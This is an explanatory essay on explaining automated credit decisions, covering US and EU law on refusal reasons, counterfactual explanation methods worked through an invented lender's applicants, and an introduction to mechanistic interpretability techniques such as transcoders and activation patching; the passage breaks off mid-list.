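In a points system every factor contributes to the total, so the lender has to decide which ones count as principal. The official interpretation suggests two methods, both of which pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may use a different method if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

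The two methods can disagree. Suppose the invented lender, which approves at 30 points, has these averages:

| | Income | Missed payments | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 0 | −15 | 25 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 39 | −5 | −3 | 31 |
| Average of all applicants | 58 | −8 | −6 | 44 |
| Ana compared with those who just passed | +1 | +5 | **−12** | −6 |
| Ana compared with all applicants | **−18** | +8 | −9 | −19 |

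Compared with people who narrowly passed, Ana has a slightly better income and a better payment record, and scores lower only on postcode, so the first method gives "postcode" as the reason. Compared with all applicants, she scores 18 points lower on income and 9 lower on postcode, so a lender that gives one reason under the second method writes "income".

Both reasons caused the refusal, since Ana would have got the loan with 5 more points for income or with a different postcode. A letter citing income would help her improve her next application, while one citing her postcode would alert her to possible discrimination. Each letter would serve a different one of the 1976 law's two aims, and the official interpretation does not specify which aim takes priority.

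The lender could avoid the problem by listing both factors, and probably would with only three input variables, but it could not list everything if there were a hundred. Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but the official interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so the choice of comparison group can keep a factor off the list. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticise explanations of this type partly for leaving the decision-maker so much discretion over what to mention.

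Ana's neighbour has the same income and postcode but two missed payments. The neighbour scores 15 points lower on missed payments and 12 points lower on postcode than applicants who just passed. A letter that mentions only the missed payments would be consistent with the lender's published rule but hard to defend under Regulation B, because a 12-point shortfall looks like a principal reason too.

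Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points. If a model counts missed payments only against people with incomes below 50, it is unclear how much of the penalty is due to the payments and how much to the income. A neural network can contain many such interactions, so its owner has to estimate each factor's contribution with an outside tool such as LIME, and cannot run either standard method directly to check whether the estimate gives similar results.

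### Key factors in a credit score

American lenders often rely on a credit score from an outside agency, in which case a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), also applies. When a lender uses such a score to refuse someone credit, what it must disclose includes the score, its date, the range of possible scores, and up to four *key factors* that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit (Federal Reserve Board, 2011).

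The FCRA defines key factors as the elements that adversely affected a person's credit score, listed in order of their effect on it. Key factors explain the score, whereas ECOA's principal reasons explain the lender's decision. The official interpretation of Regulation B states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to disclose the principal reasons. For example, a lender might obtain a mediocre score whose key factor is high card balances, but refuse the applicant because she has been in her job for only two months. She is entitled to be told about both the balances and the job.

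Landlords, employers and insurers owe the people they turn down less explanation than creditors do. The FCRA applies to anyone who acts against a person because of a credit report, but ECOA's duty to give reasons binds only creditors. A rejected rental applicant may therefore learn what lowered her score but not why the landlord refused her.

In the sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, the lender tells applicants that the reporting agency "played no part in our decision" and cannot supply specific reasons for it. SCHUFA's similar argument failed in the EU, but American law requires the lender to give the reasons and to find out whatever it needs to know to do so.

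### The CFPB's guidance on complex models

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that ECOA does not permit a lender to use a model so complex that the lender cannot accurately identify its reasons for refusing credit. It added that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB noted that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model. A lender using one must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

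This was the closest American credit regulators had come to asking for mechanism-level interpretability, although the CFPB did not require lenders to examine the internal workings of their models. A lender could comply by using a simpler model or by having good enough evidence that its approximations were accurate.

In the second circular, released in September 2023 and published in the Federal Register the following April, the CFPB (2024) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the sample forms when none of the listed reasons is accurate and specific. The checklist has 23 reasons, such as "bankruptcy" and "length of residence", and a space for others. If a lender uses a model and rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. A lender that cuts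 a credit limit because of where a customer shops would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, since "purchasing history" is too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 as part of a batch of 67 documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports that the withdrawals are not necessarily final and that the CFPB did not want the documents enforced while it reviewed its guidance.

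The withdrawal changes less than it might appear to, because the circulars were statements of policy and created no legal duties of their own. The official interpretation still contained the "actual reasons" sentence in August 2026. Under Appendix C, a lender also does not comply by ticking the "closest identifiable factor" when the real one is missing from the form, so a lender that refuses Ana over her postcode cannot tick "length of residence". The position on incomprehensible models follows fairly directly from these texts, since a lender that does not know which factors its model relied on cannot describe them accurately.

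The loss of the advice on validation is more serious. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but the CFPB no longer advises them to test the tools they use to identify those reasons. The shopping example was also useful because "specific" is vague, and without the example lenders will have more room to argue about what the word means.

A newer change affects what applicants can do with the reasons they receive. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule of April 2026, in force since 21 July, that removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes, and the duty to give reasons is not among them. Ana could still be told about her postcode. But if she suspected that it was a proxy for race,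 the unequal effect would no longer be enough under the CFPB's reading of the Act. She would have to show that the lender treated people differently because of race, for instance by choosing postcodes as a stand-in for it, and the word "postcode" in a refusal letter would be very little evidence of that.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86(1) of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives a separate right to an explanation. It covers people affected by a decision that a *deployer* takes on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have the same kind of effects as under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She does not have to prove the harm before asking for an explanation.

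The systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. According to the National Law Review, the annex includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, so Ana's claim would be against the lender, not the company that built its model.

This could recreate the gap that the Court of Justice closed in the SCHUFA case. If an agency runs the model and sells the lender a score, the lender makes the decision but arguably does not use the system, while the agency uses the system but would say it made no decision.

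The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act does not define "main elements". Suppose a loan officer sees Ana's score of 25, notes that her job is temporary, and refuses her. The system's role is easy to describe. It produced a score below the pass mark, and the officer could have overruled it but did not. The main elements of the decision certainly include the low score and the temporary job.

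It is less clear whether the main elements include the postcode, which the officer may never have seen. On a narrow reading, the score is the element and the lender need not explain what went into it. The wording gives this reading some support, since it requires an explanation of the system's role but does not mention its logic. On a broader reading, whatever drove the score is also a main element of the refusal. Recital 171 favours the broader reading, because it says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and "your score was low" gives Ana almost none. Regulation B settles the equivalent question by ruling out a missed score as a sufficient reason.

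Two national courts have asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. The first request, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* (2025), comes from a dispute between the phone company Yettel Bulgaria and a customer. Covington's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025) summarises the questions, which include whether the customer can demand the algorithm and whether a court can order the company to hand over source code. In the second case, according to EU Law Radar, the court asks whether it is enough that an expert verified the system's output using professional skill and experience. That would justify the result to the person without explaining what produced it. Both cases were undecided in May 2026, when Smith wrote about them in *First EU AI Act cases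 in front of the courts* (2026). He thought neither could yet succeed under Article 86.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). If the lender refuses Ana automatically, the GDPR already gives her a right to an explanation, so Article 86 matters mainly when a human takes a real part in the decision. The AI Act also does not affect the GDPR.

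### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed three sections of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the postponed provisions, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

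One obstacle to using Article 86 now is that Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any. Ana could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that the legislators delayed Chapter III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which has little to do with explaining a refusal.

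The other obstacle, Article 111(2), is harder to overcome. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before Chapter III applies, unless the design changes significantly on or after that date. Any credit model in use today predates the chapter's application, so a private lender that keeps its present model unchanged might owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. No court has settled these questions, but in December 2026 someone in Ana's position would be unwise to rely on Article 86.

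### What has to be true, and who checks

| Rule | What must be true of the reasons | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The lender actually considered or scored the factors it names, and it omits no principal reason | Federal and state regulators, and courts if the applicant sues |
| FCRA | The key factors lowered the person's score, and their order reflects their effect | Federal and state regulators |
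| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The explanation describes the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Data protection authorities and courts |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision taken | Market surveillance authorities and courts |

Article 86 has no equivalent of the word "actual", so a person challenging a misleading explanation has less text to rely on than an American applicant does, although a false account would hardly be an explanation of "the decision taken".

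None of these rules requires an outsider to approve a lender's reasons before the lender sends them. In the United States, several regulators share enforcement with the CFPB, including state attorneys general and the agencies that supervise banks. They may have to do more, since Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded &amp; Remaining* reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. An applicant can sue under ECOA, but she first needs some reason to doubt the lender's letter, and a stated reason such as "income" looks credible.

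In the EU, the authorities that would supervise Article 86 were due to be in place by 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) noted in July that most member states would miss the deadline. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask these supervisors for the documentation that the Act requires companies to keep. For credit models, however, most of that documentation falls under the postponed part of Chapter III, so until December 2027 there may be little on file to compare with a lender's explanation.

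## Counterfactual explanations of decisions

A lender can answer Ana without listing factors or weights by writing, "With an income of 45,000 euros you would have got the loan." This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how the input variables would have had to differ for the decision to be different. Under paragraph 62 of the ruling on the ten-euro phone contract, national courts may accept a similar explanation.

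Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to avoid the dispute over whether the GDPR grants a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Wachter and Mittelstadt had earlier argued that it does not. The paper holds that an explanation should help the person who receives it understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a different result from the same model later. It argues that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. It also doubts that a meaningful account of that logic for laypeople is possible, because large networks can have more than ten million parameters, while people can hold about seven items in working memory.

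"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" proposes that organisations give counterfactuals on request for every automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human took part. This is far broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. In return, organisations would disclose less than if they published a formula, and they would disclose nothing about other applicants.

A counterfactual explanation states that a model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that if those variables had had other values, *and all other variables had stayed the same*, it would have returned score p′. The idea comes from the philosophy of knowledge, where one can explain a belief by naming something without which the person would not hold it. For example, someone may believe a stranger is trustworthy only because the stranger is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief,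 although star signs do not make anyone trustworthy. Similarly, a counterfactual about a lender's model describes the model but does not guarantee anything about the world.

Martens and Provost had used a similar approach in 2014, according to *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025). To explain why a model labelled a website as adult content, they found the words without which the model would not have applied that label.

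### Searching for the nearest alternative

Ana would have got the loan with an income of 45, but also with an income of 90, or with an income of 60 and one missed payment. Wachter and his co-authors' answer would be no use if it picked among these at random, so the method looks for the smallest change. Call Ana's data x, the altered data x′, the model f and the desired output y′. The method searches for the x′ that minimises

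λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output for the altered data is from the desired output. The second measures how far the altered data are from Ana's real data. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second, and the program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the desired one.

The search for a counterfactual reverses training by keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting the data, so the same software can do both. The search can get stuck on an answer that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

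Almost everything then depends on the distance d. Five thousand euros, one missed payment and a different postcode have no common unit. As a first choice, the proposal divides each change by how much that variable typically varies:

d(x, x′) = the sum, over all variables k, of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the *median absolute deviation*. For income, it is the median of the applicants' distances from the median income. If five applicants earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90, the median is 50, the distances are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 40, and the MAD is 10. A change of 10 in income therefore counts as one unit. Replacing the 90 with 900 would leave the MAD at 10, so one very rich applicant cannot distort the scale. Adding up absolute changes, instead of squaring them, also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only one or two variables, which are easier to put in a letter.

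Researchers use nearly the same search to fool image classifiers. They look for a change to a picture that people can barely see but that makes the network assign a different label. The altered pictures seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues take this as a warning that the altered data must be possible as well as close to the original, and they did not think counterfactuals were yet reliable for images.

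### Five law students

To try the method out, they trained a small network to predict law students' average first-year grade from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score, and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They chose a dataset on which models readily learn a bias against black students. For five students, they then asked what would have had to be different for the predicted grade to be average (0 on the scale used).

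The first searches used plain squared distances and gave students a race of 0.3 or −0.4. After race was restricted to 0 or 1, the search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7, because a whole grade point counted no more than one exam point. Dividing by the MAD fixed this and gave the following answers.

| Student | Race | Predicted grade | Exam score | What would have given an average prediction |
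|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 0.17 | 39.0 | An exam score of 34.0 |
| 2 | White | 0.54 | 48.0 | An exam score of 32.4 |
| 3 | Black | −0.77 | 28.0 | An exam score of 33.5, and being white |
| 4 | Black | −0.83 | 28.5 | An exam score of 35.8, and being white |
| 5 | White | −0.57 | 18.3 | An exam score of 34.9 |

(Students 1 and 2 were already above average, so their counterfactuals describe how to do worse.)

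The counterfactuals change race only for the two black students, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depend on race. The same network scored all five students, but student 5 would learn nothing about the role of race from his counterfactual. Changing his race to black would have lowered his already low prediction, so a search for the smallest change that raises it would not select that change.

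Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual leaving a protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistics to be better than individual explanations at finding systematic bias.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that statements like "if you were white", as given to student 3, treat race as a property one can switch while everything else about a person stays the same. They argue that if history and social power make race what it is, there may be no otherwise identical person to compare with. They add that nobody can decide which imagined worlds are "closest" without making value judgments. The objection seems right about the statement as advice or as a description of a life. It does less to weaken the narrower finding that the network's output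 changed when a 1 was replaced with a 0, because that replacement is a clear operation on a computer.

### Ana's two counterfactuals

Ana would have got her loan with either an income of 45, which brings her to exactly 30, or an unlisted postcode, which brings her to 40. If 10 of income counts as one unit of distance, the income change has a distance of 0.5. If the postcode change has a distance greater than 0.5, the search returns the income change, and the postcode will not appear in the lender's letter.

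(This takes approval as the target. With a target score of exactly 30, the formula would treat the postcode change as a miss by 10 points, and the income answer would win whatever the postcode cost.)

The letter is true, and it serves one of the three aims very well, because Ana knows exactly what income she would need. It would also help her contest the decision if the lender had recorded her income wrongly. But she would probably conclude that she was refused for earning too little. Even if she noticed that the refusal contradicts the published rule, nothing in the letter would point her to the postcode.

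The formula also doesn't determine how much weight to give a change of postcode. Suppose one applicant in five lives in a listed postcode, and code the postcode as 1 if listed and 0 if not. The median is 0 and most applicants are at a distance of 0 from it, so the MAD is 0 and the formula would have to divide by zero. The same happens for any yes-or-no variable unless the applicants split exactly in half. Someone at the lender has to set the weight another way, and that choice determines whether Ana's explanation mentions her postcode.

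### Carl, who was refused twice over

Ana's neighbour Carl has the same income as Ana and two marks against him, the listed postcode and two missed payments. Either mark alone was enough for a refusal. He scores 5, and he would have reached 40 only if he had neither mark.

The simplest test for a cause is to ask whether the result would have been different without it. By this test, neither the missed payments nor the postcode is a cause, because removing either one alone would not have changed the result, although together they took 35 points off the applicant's score. Philosophers call a case like this *overdetermined*. The postcode does make a difference if the missed payments are also removed, so a definition of an actual cause must allow for changing other factors as well as holding them as they were.

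Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, deal with this by letting a *set* of inputs be the explanation. The set must meet two conditions: changing everything in it changes the decision, and changing only part of it does not. If C is the decision system, I the application, c the actual decision and I′(E) the application after changing the inputs in the set E, then

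C(I′(E)) ≠ c, and C(I′(E′)) = c for every smaller set E′ contained in E.

If only his two marks can change, Carl has exactly one explanation, the pair. This seems right, but it still depends on the replacement values. If his income can also change, to the average of 58 from the earlier table of applicants, then changing income alone gives him 23, which is not enough. But any two of the three changes now get him the loan, so he has three explanations instead of one.

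Worse, a nearest-change search could let the lender send Carl a true explanation that mentions neither of the marks against him. He would also have got the loan with an income of 65, and this is the closest alternative whenever the search counts changing his postcode as a distance of more than 1.5 units and erasing a missed payment as more than 1.

The lender could instead give each factor a number for its importance. SHAP, a popular method, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. Dora has the same two marks as Carl but earns 50. She scores 15, and removing either mark would get her the loan. For Carl, whichever mark is added first causes the refusal and the other changes nothing. For Dora, the first mark changes nothing and the second causes the refusal. Averaging over both orders gives each mark a weight of one half in both cases.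 The weights are identical even though Carl has to clear both marks to get the loan and Dora only one. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use abstract examples of the same structure to argue that importance weights do not explain decisions, although they may explain scores well.

### Five kinds of counterfactual

The two true sentences about Ana differ in whether changing the variable they mention guarantees her the loan. Her postcode can only change from listed to unlisted, and that change gets her the loan. A change in her income may or may not, depending on the new figure. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) use this difference to classify reasons in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. A *necessary reason* is a fact in the application without which the decision would have been different. A *sufficient reason* is something missing from the application whose presence would have changed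 the decision. Either kind can be global, covering every applicant with the same result, or local, covering one.

| Type | What it must do | Example for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Appear in every refused application | None, since refused applicants have nothing in common |
| Local necessary | Appear in her application, and reverse the decision whenever it alone changes | The listed postcode |
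| Global sufficient | Guarantee approval for anyone who has it | An income of 45 and no missed payments |
| Local sufficient, "sceptical" | Do the same, using only values she does not have now | An income of 55 and one missed payment |
| Local sufficient, "credulous" | Get her approved, given the rest of her application | An income of 45, or an unlisted postcode |

The sceptical example shows that an explanation can carry a formal guarantee without being sensible. It is logically correct but ridiculous as advice, since nobody would suggest that Ana miss a payment.

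Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods, including the nearest-change search, produce the credulous kind. They think necessary reasons would generally serve people better, because one short statement covers every possible replacement. They base this on earlier psychological research, not a new experiment. Ana's case supports their view in a different way, since the income letter omits her only local necessary reason.

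But necessary reasons do not always exist. Carl has none, because even if his postcode and his number of missed payments both changed, the new number might be three, and he would still be refused. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always give an answer while citing only facts from the person's own application and guaranteeing that any change to those facts reverses the decision. They also show that for four of the five types, finding an explanation is NP-hard even if every input is a yes or no and the formula is known. No known method is therefore fast in every case, and the quick searches that lenders would use may miss the best answer.

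### What the advice takes for granted

The strongest practical criticism of counterfactual explanations also applies to the principal reasons given in the United States, because both highlight a few input variables and withhold the rest. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions that must hold for such explanations to be useful.

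1. **A change in an input corresponds to an action.** Suppose a model also counts length of employment. An applicant who follows advice to earn more by changing jobs resets that count, and may still fall short. If she waits for a raise, she may need less extra income than the lender told her, because her length of employment grows in the meantime.
2. **The data supply a fair exchange rate between variables.** Suppose Ana's lender prices a postcode change at 0.75 units. With a MAD of 10 for income, her extra 5 costs 0.5, and the letter cites income. With other applicants and a MAD of 5, it costs 1, and the letter cites the postcode. Neither Ana nor the model has changed.
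3. **Only this decision matters to her.** Staying in a job to build up a longer record is poor advice for someone who is about to leave it for better health insurance.
4. **The model is stable, monotonic and binary.** The lender may retrain it before Ana gets her raise. It may favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five, so that someone who overshoots does worse. And "approved" may mean approved at an interest rate she would never accept.

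Wachter and colleagues anticipated some of this. They suggested that a lender could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual for a set period, and that a search can change several variables together, such as income and career. Such a promise would deal well with retraining but would not address the exchange rate.

Other researchers have tried to build the missing knowledge into the search. Work on *recourse*, a person's ability to obtain a better decision through her own actions, restricts the answers to changes that she could make. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do this by assigning a penalty to each change. If a system warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack, telling him that it would not have warned a woman doesn't help him. With an infinite penalty on changing sex, the search returns changes to his daily habits instead.

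This improves the advice, but it removes evidence. If a lender treats moving house as a very large change, its letters will always tell Ana about her income. If race were an input, the same reasoning would keep it out of every letter. Barocas and colleagues fear that people could then come to believe that factors under their control had decided the outcome. They point out that the characteristics nobody can change may be exactly the ones to mention in a statement of principal reasons. No choice of distance removes this conflict, because advice and evidence call for opposite weights. Whether people need recourse or understanding more depends partly on what they are owed. Amgoud and Cooper also mention that a method restricted to changeable inputs may find no counterfactual at all.

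Another approach is to give the applicant several answers to choose from. Wachter and colleagues recommended this, Russell developed methods for it, and so did Mothilal, Sharma and Tan. It works well for Ana, provided the set includes the postcode as well as ways to earn more. Carl could receive both "an income of 65" and "one missed payment fewer and an unlisted postcode", which would be much more informative than either alone.

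### More answers and less secrecy

Barocas and colleagues do not think better methods can remove every difficulty, and they describe three tensions. The first is a paradox about autonomy. To give Ana advice that suits her life, the lender would have to know about her health, family and plans, so it would have to invade her privacy in order to respect her choices. The second concerns power. Because the lender has to choose what to tell her, it can choose in its own interest, for example by describing how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most.

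The third is that more generous explanations reveal the model. With the invented lender, three letters are enough. Ana learns that she needed an income of 45, Carl that he needed 65, and someone in an unlisted postcode with no missed payments that she needed 30. If they compare letters and assume that every missed payment counts the same, they can work out the whole formula: 10 points for each missed payment and 15 for the postcode. This would help Ana but harm a lender that considers the formula a trade secret. With a network and hundreds of variables it would take many more letters, but Barocas and colleagues expect companies to refuse the kind of free exploration that would help applicants most.

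They propose modest remedies. Lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, lawmakers should consider requiring lenders to act in the applicant's interest, and researchers should study what people do with the explanations they get. Disclosing the method seems especially worthwhile because the explanation depends so heavily on how distance is measured. If Ana knew that the lender had counted a move as a distance of a thousand units, she would know not to infer anything from her postcode's absence from the explanation.

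### The model's inputs and the world

A counterfactual about a model is a causal claim about a computer system. Entering 45 instead of 40 makes the system approve the loan, and the lender can observe this by trying it. (A language model can also produce a counterfactual about its own answer that no one has tested.) The lender's test does not show that a higher income would make Ana more likely to repay. The model learned from patterns in past loans, and Shmueli and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees that such patterns reflect causal relationships outside the computer.

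A counterfactual explanation such as "If your CV had included Python and AI, the model would have invited you" describes how one model would have treated one applicant. The question "Does race affect the chance of an interview?" concerns an effect in the world, which researchers usually have to estimate as an average over many people. An applicant who adds the word Python to her CV might get the interview without being any better at the job.

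The distinction matters most for proxies. Suppose that race is not among the lender's inputs, but that past discrimination in housing has made the listed postcodes largely black. No counterfactual about the model's inputs can then include race. Adding race to the data would not help much if the model ignored it, because the search would hold the postcode fixed, as the definition requires, and find that race made no difference. To learn whether race affects who gets loans, one has to know how people came to live where they do, and the model does not contain that information.

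Wachter and colleagues don't use a causal model of the world because an accurate one is very hard to build and even harder to explain to laypeople. They also note that holding everything else fixed is the right approach for finding mistakes in the data. If a clerk entered Ana's income as 40 instead of 45, correcting it changes nothing else in her file. A counterfactual is therefore a more reliable guide to which entry Ana should check than to what she should change in her life.

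### Eight judges

All this assumes that readers understand a counterfactual as it was meant. Yacoby, Green and colleagues, in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested this with eight sitting US state judges who regularly used the Public Safety Assessment. This tool scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial, and local rules turn the scores into a recommendation.

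The researchers invented defendants based on real cases from Iowa. Each judge thought aloud while reading a file and the recommendation, and made a decision. The researchers then showed which single changes to the defendant's record would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and asked whether the judge wanted to reconsider. They hoped this would help the judges see how sensitive the tool was to such changes. If the recommendation depended on one old conviction, for example, a judge might ask what the conviction had been for.

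Instead, the judges at first took the changes as new facts about the defendant. Some wanted to know what the extra pending charge was, and several were puzzled that the record could have become both better and worse. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored the information. After the first four judges reacted this way, the researchers gave the other four fuller training, with concrete suggestions for using the counterfactuals. Nearly all of them could explain correctly what a counterfactual was, but they too ignored the information. One judge did say that she or he would doubt the tool if a single factor moved the recommendation by several steps.

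Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training was the reason. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had *acted* differently, such as whether careful driving would have prevented an injury, but they do not ask what they would decide about a person with a different past.

Eight judges, who each considered between four and five invented cases on average, are too few to support a general conclusion, though their agreement is striking. They were also deciding about other people, and the counterfactuals were meant to show how the tool behaved. Ana would be reading about her own application and looking for a way to get a loan, so she has a reason the judges lacked to take "with an income of 45" seriously. The result is more worrying for the loan officer who reviews her file, because the officer's position is much closer to that of the judges.

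## Mechanistic interpretability and the computation inside a model

Anyone who can run the lender's model can discover that an income of 45 would have got Ana her loan, without knowing how the model arrives at a score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the values a network computes between its input and its output. They work mostly on language models, which take text and produce the next word or piece of a word (a *token*). Some have recently studied language models that decide on mortgages or job applications, but the clearest worked example is still of a model doing addition.

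### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field by the kind of explanation it looks for. The explanation has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation concerns the network and not the software around it. Suppose the lender's network outputs 25, and a separate program compares this with a cut-off of 30 and sends the refusal. A model-level explanation covers how the network got to 25 but leaves out the cut-off. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this as a limitation, because people deal with whole systems. The explanation leaves out more when a system calls its model many times, gives it tools or combines several models.

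An *ontic* explanation refers to things that exist in the model. The simple formula that LIME fits from outside does not, though it may still be useful for roughly predicting what the model will do.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to result. "The lender refuses people in listed postcodes more often" states only a correlation, and "the lender uses postcodes to limit its losses" states a purpose. Both could be true, but neither describes how the model turns an application into a score.

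Lastly, the explanation must be *falsifiable*, which *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes to mean that it yields testable predictions. For a network, the prediction is usually that changing a particular internal value will change the output in a particular way. Researchers need such tests because convincing explanations of a network are easy to produce, and two teams have already published incompatible explanations of the same network.

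### From neurons to features

*Activations* are the numbers that a network computes for an input, such as Ana's internal totals of 50 and 25. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A language model has a long list of activations for every token, and each layer updates the list. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which are made of neurons, process the information at each token.

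A model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers think this partly explains why single neurons respond to unrelated things. The model represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose two neurons have to represent three facts about an applicant. A recent job change could be (1, 0), a large loan (0, 1) and a missed payment (1, 1). The first neuron then responds to both job changes and missed payments, so it has no single meaning, but the two neurons together distinguish the three facts. An applicant who has changed jobs *and* wants a large loan would produce (1, 1), the same pattern as a missed payment, so the scheme works only if the facts rarely occur together.

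To undo the overlap, researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, on the activations of the first. It converts a list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from the few that are not. A *transcoder* also uses a long list of mostly inactive features, but it predicts an MLP layer's outputs from the layer's inputs. It can therefore stand in for the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder only describes the activations at one point.

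In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the basic calculation has two steps. If x is what the layer receives and y is what it produces, then

a = JumpReLU(W₁x) and ŷ = W₂a

Here a lists how active each feature is, W₁ and W₂ are the transcoder's own weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises |ŷ − y|² plus a penalty for active features. Without the penalty, the transcoder could spread every concept over thousands of features, and the result would be as hard to read as the neurons. (In the full version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers.)

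The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading texts on which it is active. They can get this wrong even in arithmetic, where Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature meant "the answer ends in 5" when it stood for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

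As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder also assumes a theory of how networks represent information, in which features are rarely active and their effects simply add together. If a network represents something in another way, the autoencoder will still return a list of features, but it will be misleading.

### Patching and tracing

*Activation patching* replaces one of a model's internal values with the value from another run, to test whether the output changes. On Ana's application, the lender's two-unit network computes 50 and 25, which gives a score of 25. With an unlisted postcode, it computes 40 and 0, which gives a score of 40. If an engineer repeats Ana's run but replaces the second unit's 25 with 0, the score rises to 50. Replacing only the first unit's 50 with 40 lowers the score to 15. Ana's postcode therefore lowers her score by 25 through the second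 unit and raises it by 10 through the first.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to features. Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers suppressed the model's features for Texas and switched on features for California, which they had found by running the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Haiku then produced "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut at the same time.

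Patching requires a guess about where to look, and an *attribution graph* can supply one. The nodes of the graph are a single prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. Each arrow shows how much one node adds to another, calculated as the activity of the source multiplied by the weight of the connection.

One could draw Ana's graph by hand. Her postcode affects the score along two paths, one through each unit. Their contributions sum to 10 − 25 = −15, which is the penalty in the lender's true formula, so tracing the mechanism recovers the criterion in a network this small.

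With a real language model, the procedure is longer:

1. Train transcoders and put them in place of the MLP layers. The result is a *replacement model*.
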